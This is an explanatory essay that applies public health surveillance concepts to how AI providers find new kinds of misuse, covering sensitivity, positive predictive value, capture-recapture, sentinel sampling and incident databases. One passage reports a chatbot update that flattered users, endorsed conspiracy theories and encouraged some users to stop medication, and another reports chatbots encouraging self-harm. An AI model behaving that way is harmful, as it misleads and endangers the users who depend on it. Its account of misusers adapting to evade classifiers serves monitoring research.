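# Active surveillance for new kinds of AI misuse: what public health experience suggests

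## What does active surveillance mean, in public health and for an AI provider?

Public health surveillance is the routine collection, analysis and interpretation of health data to prevent and control disease. Health agencies use it to count cases of known diseases, track whether those diseases are spreading, and notice outbreaks, including outbreaks of something new. The word does not imply spying, though agencies do handle personal medical data and have a duty to protect them. An activity counts as surveillance because of its purpose, according to *Lexicon, Definitions, and Conceptual Framework for Public Health Surveillance*, a 2012 review by Hall, Correa and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). For example, hospital discharge records exist for administrative reasons, but they become surveillance data when an agency uses them to track disease.

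Companies that provide AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, face a comparable task. A very large number of people use their models, and some use them to do harm, such as by writing fraudulent messages or breaking into computers. Much of this misuse takes familiar forms, which providers can build detectors for. Novel misuse is harmful use that a provider has not yet described and so has no specific detector for. The provider can either wait for someone to report it or look for it itself, and epidemiologists already have terms for these two approaches.

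### Four kinds of surveillance

Passive surveillance means collecting reports that others send in, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. For example, a US doctor who diagnoses measles notifies the local health department without prompting from CDC. The department sends the report to the state, which sends it to CDC.

Active surveillance means looking for cases by a set procedure instead of waiting for reports. Typically, agency staff contact doctors, hospitals and laboratories at fixed intervals and ask what they have seen. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of a Kentucky system that solicited reports of hepatitis A in 1983. Its direct costs were staff time and telephone calls.

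Asking doctors about cases helps only under certain conditions, which CDC's *Chapter 18*, part of a manual on vaccine-preventable diseases, lists roughly as follows. Cases must be occurring, and the patients must reach a doctor or another institution that has to report. The doctor must recognise the disease, have not reported it because the paperwork is too much trouble, and be willing to report it once somebody lightens the burden. A new disease does not meet the recognition condition, because a doctor who has never heard of an illness cannot answer a question about it, however often the health department calls.

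Sentinel surveillance is the close monitoring of a few selected sites or groups that stand in for a larger population. *Surveillance*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, gives the example of influenza, for which selected sites supply positive specimens each year so that laboratories can identify the genetic type of the virus. Hall and colleagues note that sentinel sites can give a detailed picture of trends in one area or group, but that their data do not represent the whole country.

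Syndromic surveillance means watching for unusual rises in symptoms or other early signs before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. The UK Health Security Agency's weekly summary, *Syndromic surveillance* (2026), reports how many people visit family doctors, go to emergency departments or call NHS 111, a medical helpline. A jump in calls about fever and coughing can point to influenza before laboratory results arrive.

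A surveillance system can fit more than one of these categories. "Passive" and "active" describe who initiates reporting, "sentinel" describes where the agency looks, and "syndromic" describes what it counts. For example, an agency that telephones a small set of sentinel clinics every week to ask about a syndrome is doing active, sentinel and syndromic surveillance.

### Sensitivity, positive predictive value and detection lag

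In July 2001, CDC published guidelines by German and colleagues for evaluating any surveillance system. They cover nine attributes, including simplicity, flexibility and stability. Three others matter most when choosing between waiting for reports and searching for cases.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system detects, or A/(A+C) if it finds A true cases and misses C. German and colleagues also apply the word to outbreaks, which a system can detect even if it misses most individual cases. This second sense probably matters more for novel misuse. A provider that finds ten instances out of a thousand has low sensitivity to individual cases, but it now knows that the pattern exists and can start building a detector for the rest.

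Positive predictive value is the share of a system's alarms that are true cases. If the system finds A true cases and raises B false alarms, the value is A/(A+B). When it is low, staff waste time investigating false alarms, and a run of false reports can look like an outbreak.

A detector's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are real, depends on how common the misuse is as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users hold ten million conversations with a model in a week and that 100 of them are cases of some misuse. A detector catches 80 of the 100, a sensitivity of 80%, and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent conversations, or about 1,000 in total. Only 80 of its roughly 1,080 alarms are real, so its positive predictive value is about 7%. If the misuse were ten times as common, the same detector would catch 800 cases with roughly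 the same 1,000 false alarms, and the value would rise to 44%. Loosening the detector to catch the remaining cases would usually add false alarms too, so raising sensitivity tends to lower positive predictive value.

Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure. Investigating the alarms gives A and B, but C is the number of cases the system missed. Evaluators have to get C from an outside source, such as medical records, or estimate it by capture-recapture, which infers the total number of cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists.

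The problem is worst when a system reports no cases, since zero may only mean that no one looked. The Pan American Health Organization addressed this while eliminating polio from the Americas. It asked clinics to report every child with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limp weakness that can be caused by polio or other conditions, and then investigated each child for polio. CDC puts the background rate, in the absence of polio, at about one case per 100,000 children under 15. If a region reported paralysis at that rate or higher and found no polio, it could trust that result. A lower rate suggested that its search was inadequate. CDC adds that few other vaccine-preventable diseases have such a benchmark, and AI misuse has no obvious one.

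Detection lag is the time from the first case until somebody recognises the pattern. German and colleagues use the broader term "timeliness" and break it into steps: the patient notices symptoms and sees a doctor, the doctor orders a test, the laboratory returns a result, and somebody informs the health agency. The agency then needs time to see that separate reports belong together. Faster reporting shortens only some of these steps. Prompt reports of a new disease may still give the wrong diagnosis, and the lag then continues until somebody questions that diagnosis.

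### Why a new disease has no case definition

All these measures depend on a shared case definition, the written criteria for what counts as a case. For an outbreak, the criteria usually combine symptoms and laboratory results with limits on time, place and person. A definition can also set different criteria for suspected and confirmed cases. Under the 1996 US definition of measles in CDC's *Lesson 1*, a chapter of an epidemiology course, any fever with a rash counted as a suspected case, while a confirmed case needed a positive laboratory test or a link to another confirmed case. A shared definition lets officials compare counts from different places and years, because a difference is then likely to be real rather than a result of how people classified cases.

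How strict a case definition should be depends on its purpose. The definition of a suspected case of rubella covers any generalised rash illness that starts suddenly, so it includes nearly all rubella, but also measles, chickenpox and some drug allergies. Officials accept such loose definitions when missing a case would be dangerous. An investigator looking for the source of a food-poisoning outbreak wants a strict definition, and counts only patients whose infection a laboratory has confirmed.

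A new disease has no definition of either sort at first, and somebody has to write one before knowing what the disease is. CDC published its first definition of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) on March 21, 2003. There was no laboratory test yet, so the definition required an unexplained respiratory illness with fever, plus recent close contact with a suspected patient or travel to an affected area. CDC added laboratory criteria once scientists identified a new coronavirus as the cause. It changed the definition several more times by June and published a much more complex version in December.

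With AIDS the process took years. The task force that CDC set up in 1981 began by writing a case definition, as two of the agency's veterans recall (Curran and Jaffe, in *AIDS*). It counted people under 60 with biopsy-proven Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer, and people with certain life-threatening infections, as long as no known cause explained their weak immunity. The definition was strict enough to show that an epidemic was under way, but it left out many milder illnesses that doctors were seeing in the same communities. In its September 1982 *Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, CDC warned that the definition might miss part of the disease's range and might also include some patients who were not part of the epidemic. The agency revised the definition in 1985, 1987 and 1993.

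Systematic counting requires a case definition, but people can write the first definition only after somebody has noticed a few odd cases. An AI provider has the same problem with new kinds of misuse. A case definition for a known kind of fraud might specify what the user asks for, how many targets the messages address and how many accounts take part, but the provider can't write those criteria for a scheme that nobody has noticed.

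### Where an AI provider's knowledge comes from

A provider's passive surveillance consists of user reports and outside tips, such as a complaint from a fraud victim, evidence from a security researcher or a police inquiry about an account. These can reveal new kinds of misuse, but only after someone outside the company has noticed the misuse, connected it with the model and reported it.

A misuse classifier is an automated detector that developers train to flag conversations matching a known kind of misuse. This is an active search, even though the classifier waits for conversations to arrive, because it follows a fixed procedure to examine records that nobody has complained about. A classifier is in effect a case definition in the form of software, and like a case definition, it can miss new kinds of cases. It may catch a new scheme that resembles an old one, but it misses schemes that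 don't. Its sensitivity for the old kind of misuse doesn't measure how much new misuse it misses.

Open-ended search of usage is an active search for unknown cases. The usual method is clustering, which automatically groups similar conversations without categories fixed in advance. Analysts then look through the groups for anything strange. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) introduced a tool that works this way, now called Anthropic Insights. Such a search produces signals, which are unexplained patterns that merit investigation but prove nothing yet. The closest equivalent in public health is syndromic surveillance, which also starts before a diagnosis, although people usually choose the symptoms to track beforehand.

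A provider could also use sentinel surveillance, examining a small sample of conversations closely or watching a few types of account carefully, and treating them as a guide to the rest. The results of one method can also be used in another. A tip or a signal can lead to an investigation, which produces a written description that is then used to build a classifier, much as the SARS definition moved from symptoms to a laboratory test.

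### Where misuse differs from disease

A health agency has to obtain its data from other people, and much of the effort in active surveillance goes into persuading busy doctors to answer. An AI provider already holds the records of use on its own platform. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) explain in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that whoever hosts a model receives and processes the usage data. Most of the conditions on CDC's list therefore don't apply, since no patient has to visit a clinic and no doctor has to fill in a form, but the provider still has to recognize the misuse.

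A provider may hold the records and still struggle to understand them. When Anthropic announced its tool in December 2024, it said that the scale and variety of use made comprehensive safety monitoring very difficult, and that privacy was a further obstacle. A provider's records are also incomplete, because they don't cover what its users do on competitors' platforms. People can download a model with openly available weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on their own hardware, and Stein and colleagues point out that usage data would then be hard to collect at scale. Outsiders see even less, because what Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* calls "a handful of labs" hold the data on real-world use. This makes it hard for anyone else to check a provider's report of zero cases.

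Misusers also adapt to detection deliberately, whereas microbes only evolve. After a provider closes someone's account, that person can reword the request, spread the work over several accounts or move to another model. This undermines the point in the 2001 guidelines that a system with low sensitivity can still track trends as long as the sensitivity stays roughly constant. If misusers learn to avoid a classifier, it will count fewer cases even though the misuse continues, and the drop could be mistaken for success. Adaptation also makes openness risky. Health agencies publish their case definitions so that every doctor can apply them, but a provider that published precise detection criteria would help misusers evade them. Stein and colleagues similarly worry that information about incidents and misuse could help malign actors, and conclude that sharing it needs coordination.

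Finally, the harm usually happens off the platform. A doctor who examines a measles patient sees the case and the harm together. A provider may see someone ask for a persuasive letter from a bank, but not whether the letter was sent or anyone lost money. The same request could come from a fraudster, a novelist or a company training its staff to spot fraud. In epidemiological terms, the provider is often monitoring exposure rather than illness, which is closer to tracking tobacco use than to counting heart attacks. This makes positive predictive value hard to establish, because the records that triggered an alert may not show whether it was correct. Victims, banks, the police and others outside the company have the missing evidence, so even a provider that searches its own usage thoroughly still needs their reports.

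## How much does waiting for reports miss?

Where researchers have checked, passive surveillance has often missed between a third and two-thirds of the cases that doctors or laboratories had diagnosed. It misses far more if the count includes people who never saw a doctor. Researchers have measured the gap either by running an active search alongside a passive system and comparing the results, or by using two incomplete lists of cases to estimate how many cases appear on neither.

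### What telephoning doctors adds

Vermont ran the clearest test, because its health department chose at random which primary care offices to call. From June 1980 to May 1981, it telephoned half of the state's offices every week to ask for reports of hepatitis, measles, rubella and salmonellosis. The other half reported on their own initiative, as before. *Comparison of an active and passive surveillance system of primary care providers* (Vogt, LaRue and colleagues, 1983) found that the telephoned offices made twice as many reports per patient as the others, and that their reports were more complete. Because of the random selection, the two halves probably saw similar amounts of disease, so the calls should account for most of the difference.

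Vermont's health department estimated that the active system cost $19,271 for the year and the passive one $2,303, figures that CDC reprinted in its 1988 guidelines for evaluating surveillance. Public health nurses accounted for $14,025 of the active total, while the passive system used none of their time. Vermont therefore spent about eight times as much to get twice as many reports. If the two halves saw similar numbers of patients, each additional report cost about seven times as much as one from the passive system.

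The value of an extra report depends on what officials can do with it. Kentucky's 1983 system for soliciting reports of hepatitis A ran for 22 weeks and brought in 2.8 times as many cases as passive reporting. It found nine additional cases, which implies a total of about 14 instead of five. Health workers then traced 38 more contacts of patients and offered them immune globulin, an injection that can prevent hepatitis A after exposure. This prevented an estimated seven cases. The system cost $5,616, and Hinds, Skaggs and Bergeisen (1985) estimated that its benefits were 2.5 times its costs. With so few cases, two or three more or fewer would have changed that ratio a lot. Hepatitis A is also a favourable example, because officials can identify the people each patient may have exposed and protect them with a cheap treatment.

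Active surveillance finds more cases than waiting for reports, but not necessarily sooner. According to CDC, a controlled trial published by Thacker and colleagues in 1986 found that active surveillance increased sensitivity without improving timeliness. One likely reason is that a telephone call shortens only the time between diagnosis and report. In an earlier study of shigellosis, an intestinal infection, health officials learned of the typical case 11 days after symptoms began, long enough for the patient to infect others.

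### Which cases go missing

In a study of viral hepatitis in Pierce County, Washington, passive reporting missed some types of hepatitis far more often than others, so an agency could not have corrected its counts by scaling them all up equally. From March to August 1984, researchers surveyed all the county's primary sources of medical care, including the private doctors most likely to see hepatitis patients. Alter (1987) reported that passive surveillance had been about 65% complete overall. The active search found no more hepatitis A than passive reporting had, but it found 50% more hepatitis B and 138% more "non-A, non-B" hepatitis. Passive reports had therefore captured about two-thirds of the hepatitis B cases and only 42% of the non-A, non-B cases.

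Doctors diagnosed non-A, non-B hepatitis when tests had ruled out the two known hepatitis viruses. Many of these patients probably had hepatitis C, but scientists didn't identify that virus until 1989. Passive reporting in Pierce County therefore did worst on the disease that doctors understood least. Results from one county over six months can't establish a general rule, but they are discouraging for anyone who hopes voluntary reports will reveal something new.

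The missing patients also differed from the ones in the reports. Gay men made up 20% of hepatitis B patients under passive surveillance and 52% under active surveillance. The share of non-A, non-B hepatitis patients who had received blood transfusions rose from 9% to 24%. An official relying on passive reports would have underestimated both risks and might have aimed prevention at the wrong groups. But the missing cases don't seem to explain the whole increase. Even if every additional hepatitis B patient had been a gay man, the share would have risen to only about 47%. The active search probably also recorded risk factors that ordinary reports left out.

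The 65% figure may make passive surveillance look more effective than it was in a typical county, because Pierce County was already part of a long-running hepatitis study that had encouraged doctors to report.

### Where the cases get lost

A passive system's sensitivity is the product of three probabilities: that the patient seeks care, that the doctor makes the right diagnosis and that somebody reports it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of patients see a doctor, that doctors correctly diagnose 80% of those, and that they report 40% of their diagnoses. The system then detects 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 16%, of all cases. If weekly calls double the reporting rate to 80%, the number of reports doubles, as it did in Vermont. Sensitivity rises to 32%, but the system still misses about two-thirds of cases. For a disease that no doctor recognises, the probability of a correct diagnosis is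 close to zero, so the calls barely raise sensitivity.

The first step can lose the most cases. *The impact of diarrhoea measurement methods for under 5s*, a 2022 systematic review covering low- and middle-income countries, compared community surveys with counts of visits to health facilities. The diarrhoea rate based on visits was 97% lower (95% confidence interval: 94% to 98%). No study had used both methods on the same population, so the reviewers compared different studies and adjusted for differences such as region and year. The exact figure is uncertain, but such a large gap is plausible because parents treat most childhood diarrhoea at home.

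Regular calls add little when the passive system already works well. In Seattle child-care centres, active surveillance and "enhanced passive" surveillance had comparable sensitivity. In enhanced passive surveillance, the health department does more to encourage reporting and make it easy, then leaves the centres to make contact. In Vermont, by contrast, nobody had prompted the doctors in the comparison group. The advantage of active surveillance therefore probably depends on how many recognised cases were going unreported, and on whether a less laborious method than regular calls would have got them reported.

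Vermont's later experience suggests that cheaper measures could have helped. Schramm, Vogt and Mamolen surveyed 192 primary care physicians for *The Surveillance of Communicable Disease in Vermont* (1991), and only 18% said they always reported notifiable diseases. Among the others, 66% assumed the laboratory would do it, 40% had no copy of the list of diseases and 29% didn't know they had to report. Only 11% said reporting took too much time, and 2% said it wasn't important. A letter with the list attached would have addressed several of the most common reasons for not reporting.

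The 1980–81 trial had revealed so much under-reporting that Vermont began requiring laboratories to report too, and it surveyed its 23 clinical laboratories every week. In 1986 and 1987 laboratories sent the first report for 1,160 of 1,636 confirmed cases, or 71%, while doctors' offices sent the first report for 160. These figures include only cases that the state heard about, so they don't show how many it missed. Laboratories supplied most first reports of intestinal infections such as salmonellosis, but only 25% for a group that included measles and whooping cough. Schramm and colleagues add that some notifiable diseases have no definitive laboratory test, which is also true of any new disease at first.

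*Infectious disease surveillance system descriptors*, a proposed standard vocabulary for surveillance systems, lists two other arrangements. In zero reporting, clinics send a report at fixed intervals even if they have seen no cases, so the agency can tell a clinic with no cases from one that has stopped reporting. In automated transfer, software sends every diagnosed case from electronic records to the agency. This removes the reporting step, but someone still has to diagnose the case.

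### Estimating the cases that nobody saw

An active search misses cases too, so comparing it with passive reports gives only a minimum for the number of cases that passive surveillance misses. Capture-recapture estimates the total number of cases from two incomplete lists. Zoologists used it first, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the population.

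Epidemiologists use lists of patients in place of batches of animals. Suppose that list A comes from doctors and list B from laboratories. If the lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a patient neither more nor less likely to be on the other, then list A should contain the same share of list B's cases as of all cases:

overlap / list B = list A / total

Rearranging gives the estimate:

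total = (list A × list B) / overlap

With 60 cases on list A, 50 on list B and 20 on both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different cases, so about 60 cases are on neither. List A's sensitivity is 60/150, or 40%. This can also be calculated directly from the overlap, since list A contains 20 of the 50 cases on list B.

The estimate depends heavily on the lists being independent. Suppose the true total is 150 and the lists still contain 60 and 50 cases, but laboratories remind doctors to report. Patients on one list are then more likely to be on the other, so the overlap might be 30 and the formula would give a total of only 100. If the lists instead tend to cover different patients, such as those of private and public clinics, the overlap might be 10 and the estimate 300.

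| Relation between the lists | Overlap | Different cases seen | Estimated total (true total 150) | Apparent sensitivity of list A (true value 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Positively dependent | 30 | 80 | 100 | 60% |
| Negatively dependent | 10 | 100 | 300 | 20% |

Positive dependence is the more dangerous error because it makes a surveillance system look more complete than it is. It can arise even if the people who compile the lists never communicate. Severely ill patients are more likely both to have a laboratory test and to have a doctor who reports them, so they appear on both lists, while mild cases appear on neither. A group with no chance of appearing on either list is left out of the estimate. An AI provider could compare outside tips with its own detections in the same way, but careful misusers would tend to be missing from both.

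In *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, Durusoy and Karababa (2010) found 560 cases of hepatitis A in laboratory records for 2003 and 587 in doctors' notifications. Of these, 177 were on both lists, making 970 different cases. Using a version of the formula with a small correction for chance, they estimated a total of 1,852 cases. By that estimate, nearly half the cases were on neither list, and doctors had notified about 32%. Durusoy and Karababa thought a laboratory diagnosis might make notification more likely, in which case the estimate would be too low. But one large hospital couldn't supply its laboratory data for the first three and a half months of the year, which would make the estimate too high.

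The method worked poorly for some other diseases in the same study. For measles, laboratories had five cases and doctors had notified 272, but no patient was on both lists, so the formula would have required dividing by zero. Most of the notified patients had gone to health centres that did no measles testing. For hepatitis C, one formula gave a total of 2,081 and another gave 11,359 from the same data. The two formulas give similar totals when the lists are about the same length, as they were for hepatitis A, but for hepatitis C the laboratory list had 1,757 cases and the doctors' list had 89. Readers therefore need to see the underlying lists to judge how far to trust a capture-recapture total.

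### An evaluation from Italy

In 2018, Italy's national surveillance system seems to have missed about a third of the cases of invasive meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis and blood poisoning. These cases should be easy to track, because the disease is severe, nearly all patients go to hospital, and the system counts only laboratory-confirmed cases. *Evaluation of the national surveillance system for invasive meningococcal disease, Italy, 2015–2018* (Andrianou, Riccardo and colleagues, 2021) compared the system's records with hospital discharge records. For 2018, the system had 170 cases, the hospitals had 203, and 135 matched, which gave a sensitivity of 135/203, or 66.5%, and a positive predictive value of 135/170, or 79.4%.

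The second figure, 79.4%, treats the hospital records as a complete list, so it counts the 35 surveillance cases without a match as false alarms. But a laboratory had confirmed those cases, and it seems more likely that most were real and that the hospitals had coded them wrongly or the researchers had failed to match them. Capture-recapture would treat all 35 as real and estimate the total at 170 × 203 / 135, or about 256 cases, of which the two lists together contain 238. The surveillance system's sensitivity would still be 66.5%, but the 79.4% would now measure how complete the hospital records were. Andrianou and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital records may not be a reliable standard.

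Errors in matching can also look like missed cases. In the data for 2015 to 2017, 42% of the surveillance records without an exact date of birth had no match, compared with 21% of those with one. Patients who fell ill in December were also harder to match, perhaps because their hospital stay appeared in the next year's files. The estimates also depend on which hospital cases are counted. Leaving out patients for whom meningococcal disease was only a secondary diagnosis raised sensitivity for those years from 71.4% to 80.6% and lowered positive predictive value from 77.5% to 66.9%.

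National averages also hid weak spots, as averages had in Pierce County. From 2015 to 2017, the system's sensitivity ranged from 40% in Calabria to 100% in several small regions with few cases. Among hospital patients aged 60 or over, 57% had no matching surveillance record, compared with 16% of those under 15.

### Counting reports of harm from AI

Nobody has a list of all harm from AI that could serve the same purpose as Italy's hospital records. The best-known public collections rely on news coverage. One of them, the AI Incident Database, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, drawn from about 5,300 reports. This is passive surveillance that relies on journalists instead of doctors. An incident is included only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and finds it newsworthy.

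Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a collection against a better record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the database's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Slow news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation.

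The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance, was (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Someone using the database to judge whether the problem was growing or under control would have done barely better than guessing.

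This comparison is somewhat unfair to the database because the two records use different case definitions. The database includes crashes of Teslas under human supervision and some incidents outside California, and it favors dramatic incidents, while the state counts every collision. Still, people cite totals from such databases as evidence of how much harm AI causes, and those totals have the same faults. California's record is also passive surveillance, but it works much better because the companies are few and known, the law defines what counts, and there are penalties for not complying.

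The mileage figures matter as much as the collision reports, because without them nobody could calculate the rate of incidents per mile. A count of incidents depends on the amount of use, the rate of harm per use and the chance that somebody reports the harm, so if the count doubles, any of the three may have doubled. In the self-driving data, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. The fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the evidence that the cars became safer is weak.

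The three quantities can change very differently, as chatbot conversations about self-harm show. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, the researchers estimated that there were actually 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of about 70%. The total number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which the chatbot encouraged users or failed to discourage them fell from about 60% to 33%.

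These estimates are rough. They depend on OpenAI's figures holding for every other company's chatbots, and the researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell. But the databases contain only a handful of entries, compared with millions of conversations, and no reasonable correction would close that gap. Most of these conversations were private, so nobody outside them had anything to report.

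Deliberate misuse is even harder to assess. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and couldn't classify either, because attackers don't declare what they do and failed attacks go unreported. They also say the method won't identify new ways of causing harm. It needs a precise question about a known harm, much as a disease count needs a case definition.

New legal reporting duties won't fill the gap soon. As of May 2026, according to the same paper, the EU's AI Act required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and providers and deployers of high-risk systems, to report serious incidents. It didn't require authorities to combine or publish those reports. California's law applied only to a few developers of the most advanced models and covered only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's similar law takes effect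 in 2027. Neither state law would cover an ordinary new fraud scheme.

News reports can still help people notice changes. Abraham and colleagues read the database's accounts of self-driving incidents and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and the 2023 accident that led Cruise to stop. They presumably already knew the industry's history, so this isn't a fair test of whether they would have spotted the changes at the time. But their reading suggests that a few detailed reports can reveal an event even when they can't show how common it is.

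### Asking users to report

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting reports from the people who use AI systems, without relying on journalists. People who interact with a particular system would report specific experiences that seemed harmful, an administrator would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns would lead to action, such as withdrawing a model. The researchers knew of no public system for AI in mainstream use that does all three. The vaccine safety system in the United States works similarly, though drug and vaccine regulators also have trouble with under-reporting.

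Users can report unexpected failures without being told what to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of the model flattering them and agreeing with almost anything, a behavior called sycophancy. The model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI hadn't caught the problem before release, but it withdrew the update after about a week of complaints.

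Dai and colleagues don't think social media can do this reliably. The problem affected a great many users at once, and the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread widely. A failure that affected only a small group, or produced dull screenshots, might have gone unnoticed. Around the same time, Reddit users described severe delusions that seemed to develop over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines but didn't lead to a similarly quick response. The researchers suggest this was partly because individual stories are easier to dismiss than evidence of a pattern, although they accept that the problem was also harder to fix.

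This is why the researchers put so much weight on combining reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards each complaint to the bank, which must respond. That may help the customer, but the researchers knew of no case in which patterns across complaints had led to enforcement or new laws, even though academics have found worrying patterns in the same data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had more success when it collected reports from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people outside the English-speaking world were worst affected.

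An AI company running its own reporting system would know when it had changed the model, could check reports against its logs and could fix problems directly, but it could also ignore unwelcome findings. A government body or charity would be more independent but would know little beyond the reports. Either kind of administrator would have the problem Pierce County had with hepatitis, because some groups and some kinds of harm produce fewer reports than others. A rise in reports might also reflect publicity about the reporting system. Collecting more reports doesn't solve this, so the administrator needs separate information about who uses the system and how often.

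User reports are better at catching faults in a model than deliberate misuse. A user whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may notice and complain, but someone who uses a chatbot to write scam letters got what they wanted and has good reason to keep quiet. The person who receives a letter might report it, and Dai and colleagues allow for reports from people who are affected by a system without using it. But the recipient would rarely know which model, if any, had written the letter.

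## What can a few chosen monitoring sites or samples detect?

A few well-chosen sites can track the rise and fall of a common disease about as well as a much larger network, and they can reveal a new disease while it is still rare. They find only a small share of individual cases, but one confirmed case of a new virus is enough for a health agency to start looking for others. An AI provider that examines a random sample of conversations is in a similar position, and the same arithmetic shows how large a campaign of misuse must be before the sample will probably include it. (The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system, despite its name, is a network of linked medical records.)

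### How agencies choose influenza clinics

Many sentinel clinics are the ones that volunteered. In 2007 Iowa's health department had 19 volunteer sites reporting influenza-like illness, which roughly means a fever with a cough or sore throat. Other countries have used practical criteria. Burkina Faso looked for places with many patients, willing staff and a refrigerator for specimens, according to *Sentinel surveillance of influenza in Burkina Faso*, and its first six sites were all in the two largest cities. Indonesia began by shortlisting, from 2,165 hospitals, those that had already done respiratory surveillance acceptably (Susilarini, Sitorus and colleagues, 2014, *Application of WHO's guideline for the selection of sentinel sites*). These criteria favor sites that will report reliably, but those sites may not be typical of the country.

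The number of sites an agency needs depends on what it wants to know. In *How many suffice?*, Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues (2013) treated two million billing records from Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, as a complete list of Iowa's influenza-like cases over eight seasons. They simulated which cases different sets of clinics would have seen. In the simulations, 17 well-placed sites caught as large a share of cases as the existing 19. About eight sites, 59% fewer than the existing network, were enough to follow the start, peak and end of each outbreak as well as that network did.

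A study of Texas suggests why so few sites can be enough. In *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012) built a network one clinic at a time, each time adding the one that most improved predictions of statewide hospital admissions. Only two of the first ten clinics were in major population centers. Influenza rose and fell at about the same time in the big cities, so data from a clinic in San Antonio were also a good guide to influenza in Austin and Dallas. This network outperformed one that put clinics within 20 miles of as many people as possible.

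Both studies were simulations that relied on years of records of a familiar disease. No such records exist for a disease that has just appeared, so nobody can optimize a network for it this way.

### How many specimens it takes to find a new virus

Influenza clinics also send specimens to laboratories, which check whether any contain a virus that isn't one of the usual seasonal strains. Suppose that a share p of influenza specimens contain a new virus and a laboratory tests n specimens at random. Each specimen has a probability of 1 − p of not containing it, so the chance of finding at least one that does is

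1 − (1 − p)^n

The *Influenza Virologic Surveillance Right Size Roadmap* (2022), by CDC and the Association of Public Health Laboratories, sets US testing targets that give a 95% chance each week of finding a new virus once it reaches a given share of positive specimens. At the peak of the season that share is 1 in 700, which requires testing 2,095 positive specimens a week nationwide. As the season builds up or winds down, the share is 1 in 200, which requires 598. In summer, when laboratories receive very few specimens, it is 1 in 4, which requires 11.

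The 1 in 200 figure is roughly the level at which laboratories first detected the 2009 pandemic strain, when seasonal influenza was declining. The target is stricter at the seasonal peak because there are more ordinary influenza specimens, so the same number of infections with a new virus makes up a smaller share of the total. Laboratories then have to test more specimens to keep the same chance of finding the new virus.

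States don't always meet these targets. New York's share of the peak-season target is 124 specimens a week. *Influenza Virus Surveillance from the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, which reviews 25 years of New York's records, found that the state's laboratories never tested that many in one week during the first eleven years. They first reached the target during the 2009 pandemic, when the new virus was already spreading, and have reached it in about half the seasons since.

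Measuring how common influenza is takes far fewer specimens than finding something rare. CDC and APHL calculate that to estimate the share of patients with respiratory illness who have influenza to within five percentage points, a state needs to test 325 of these patients a week at the peak of the season and 137 at the start and end. That many tests are enough to follow a season, but far too few to reliably find a virus present in 1 of every 700 positive specimens.

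### How many cases never reach a laboratory

The targets describe the specimens that laboratories receive, but most infections never produce one. Morris, Gilmer and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Novel Influenza Viruses Through Community and Healthcare Testing*, estimated the chance that US testing would find a new influenza virus when only 100 people had it. They multiplied the probabilities of each step between infection and identification. For urgent care clinics and emergency departments, the midpoints of their assumptions are roughly these:

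- 60% of infected people develop symptoms.
- 15% of those go to urgent care or an emergency department.
- Staff test 50% of those patients.
- 67.5% of the tests happen while the virus is still detectable.
- The test works 90% of the time.
- The clinic forwards 50% of positive specimens to a public health laboratory, which can tell a new virus from a seasonal one.

Together these give each infection about a 1.4% chance of detection. With 100 infections, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.014)^100, or about 75%. The full model, which allowed for uncertainty in each step, gave a median chance of 72% per month.

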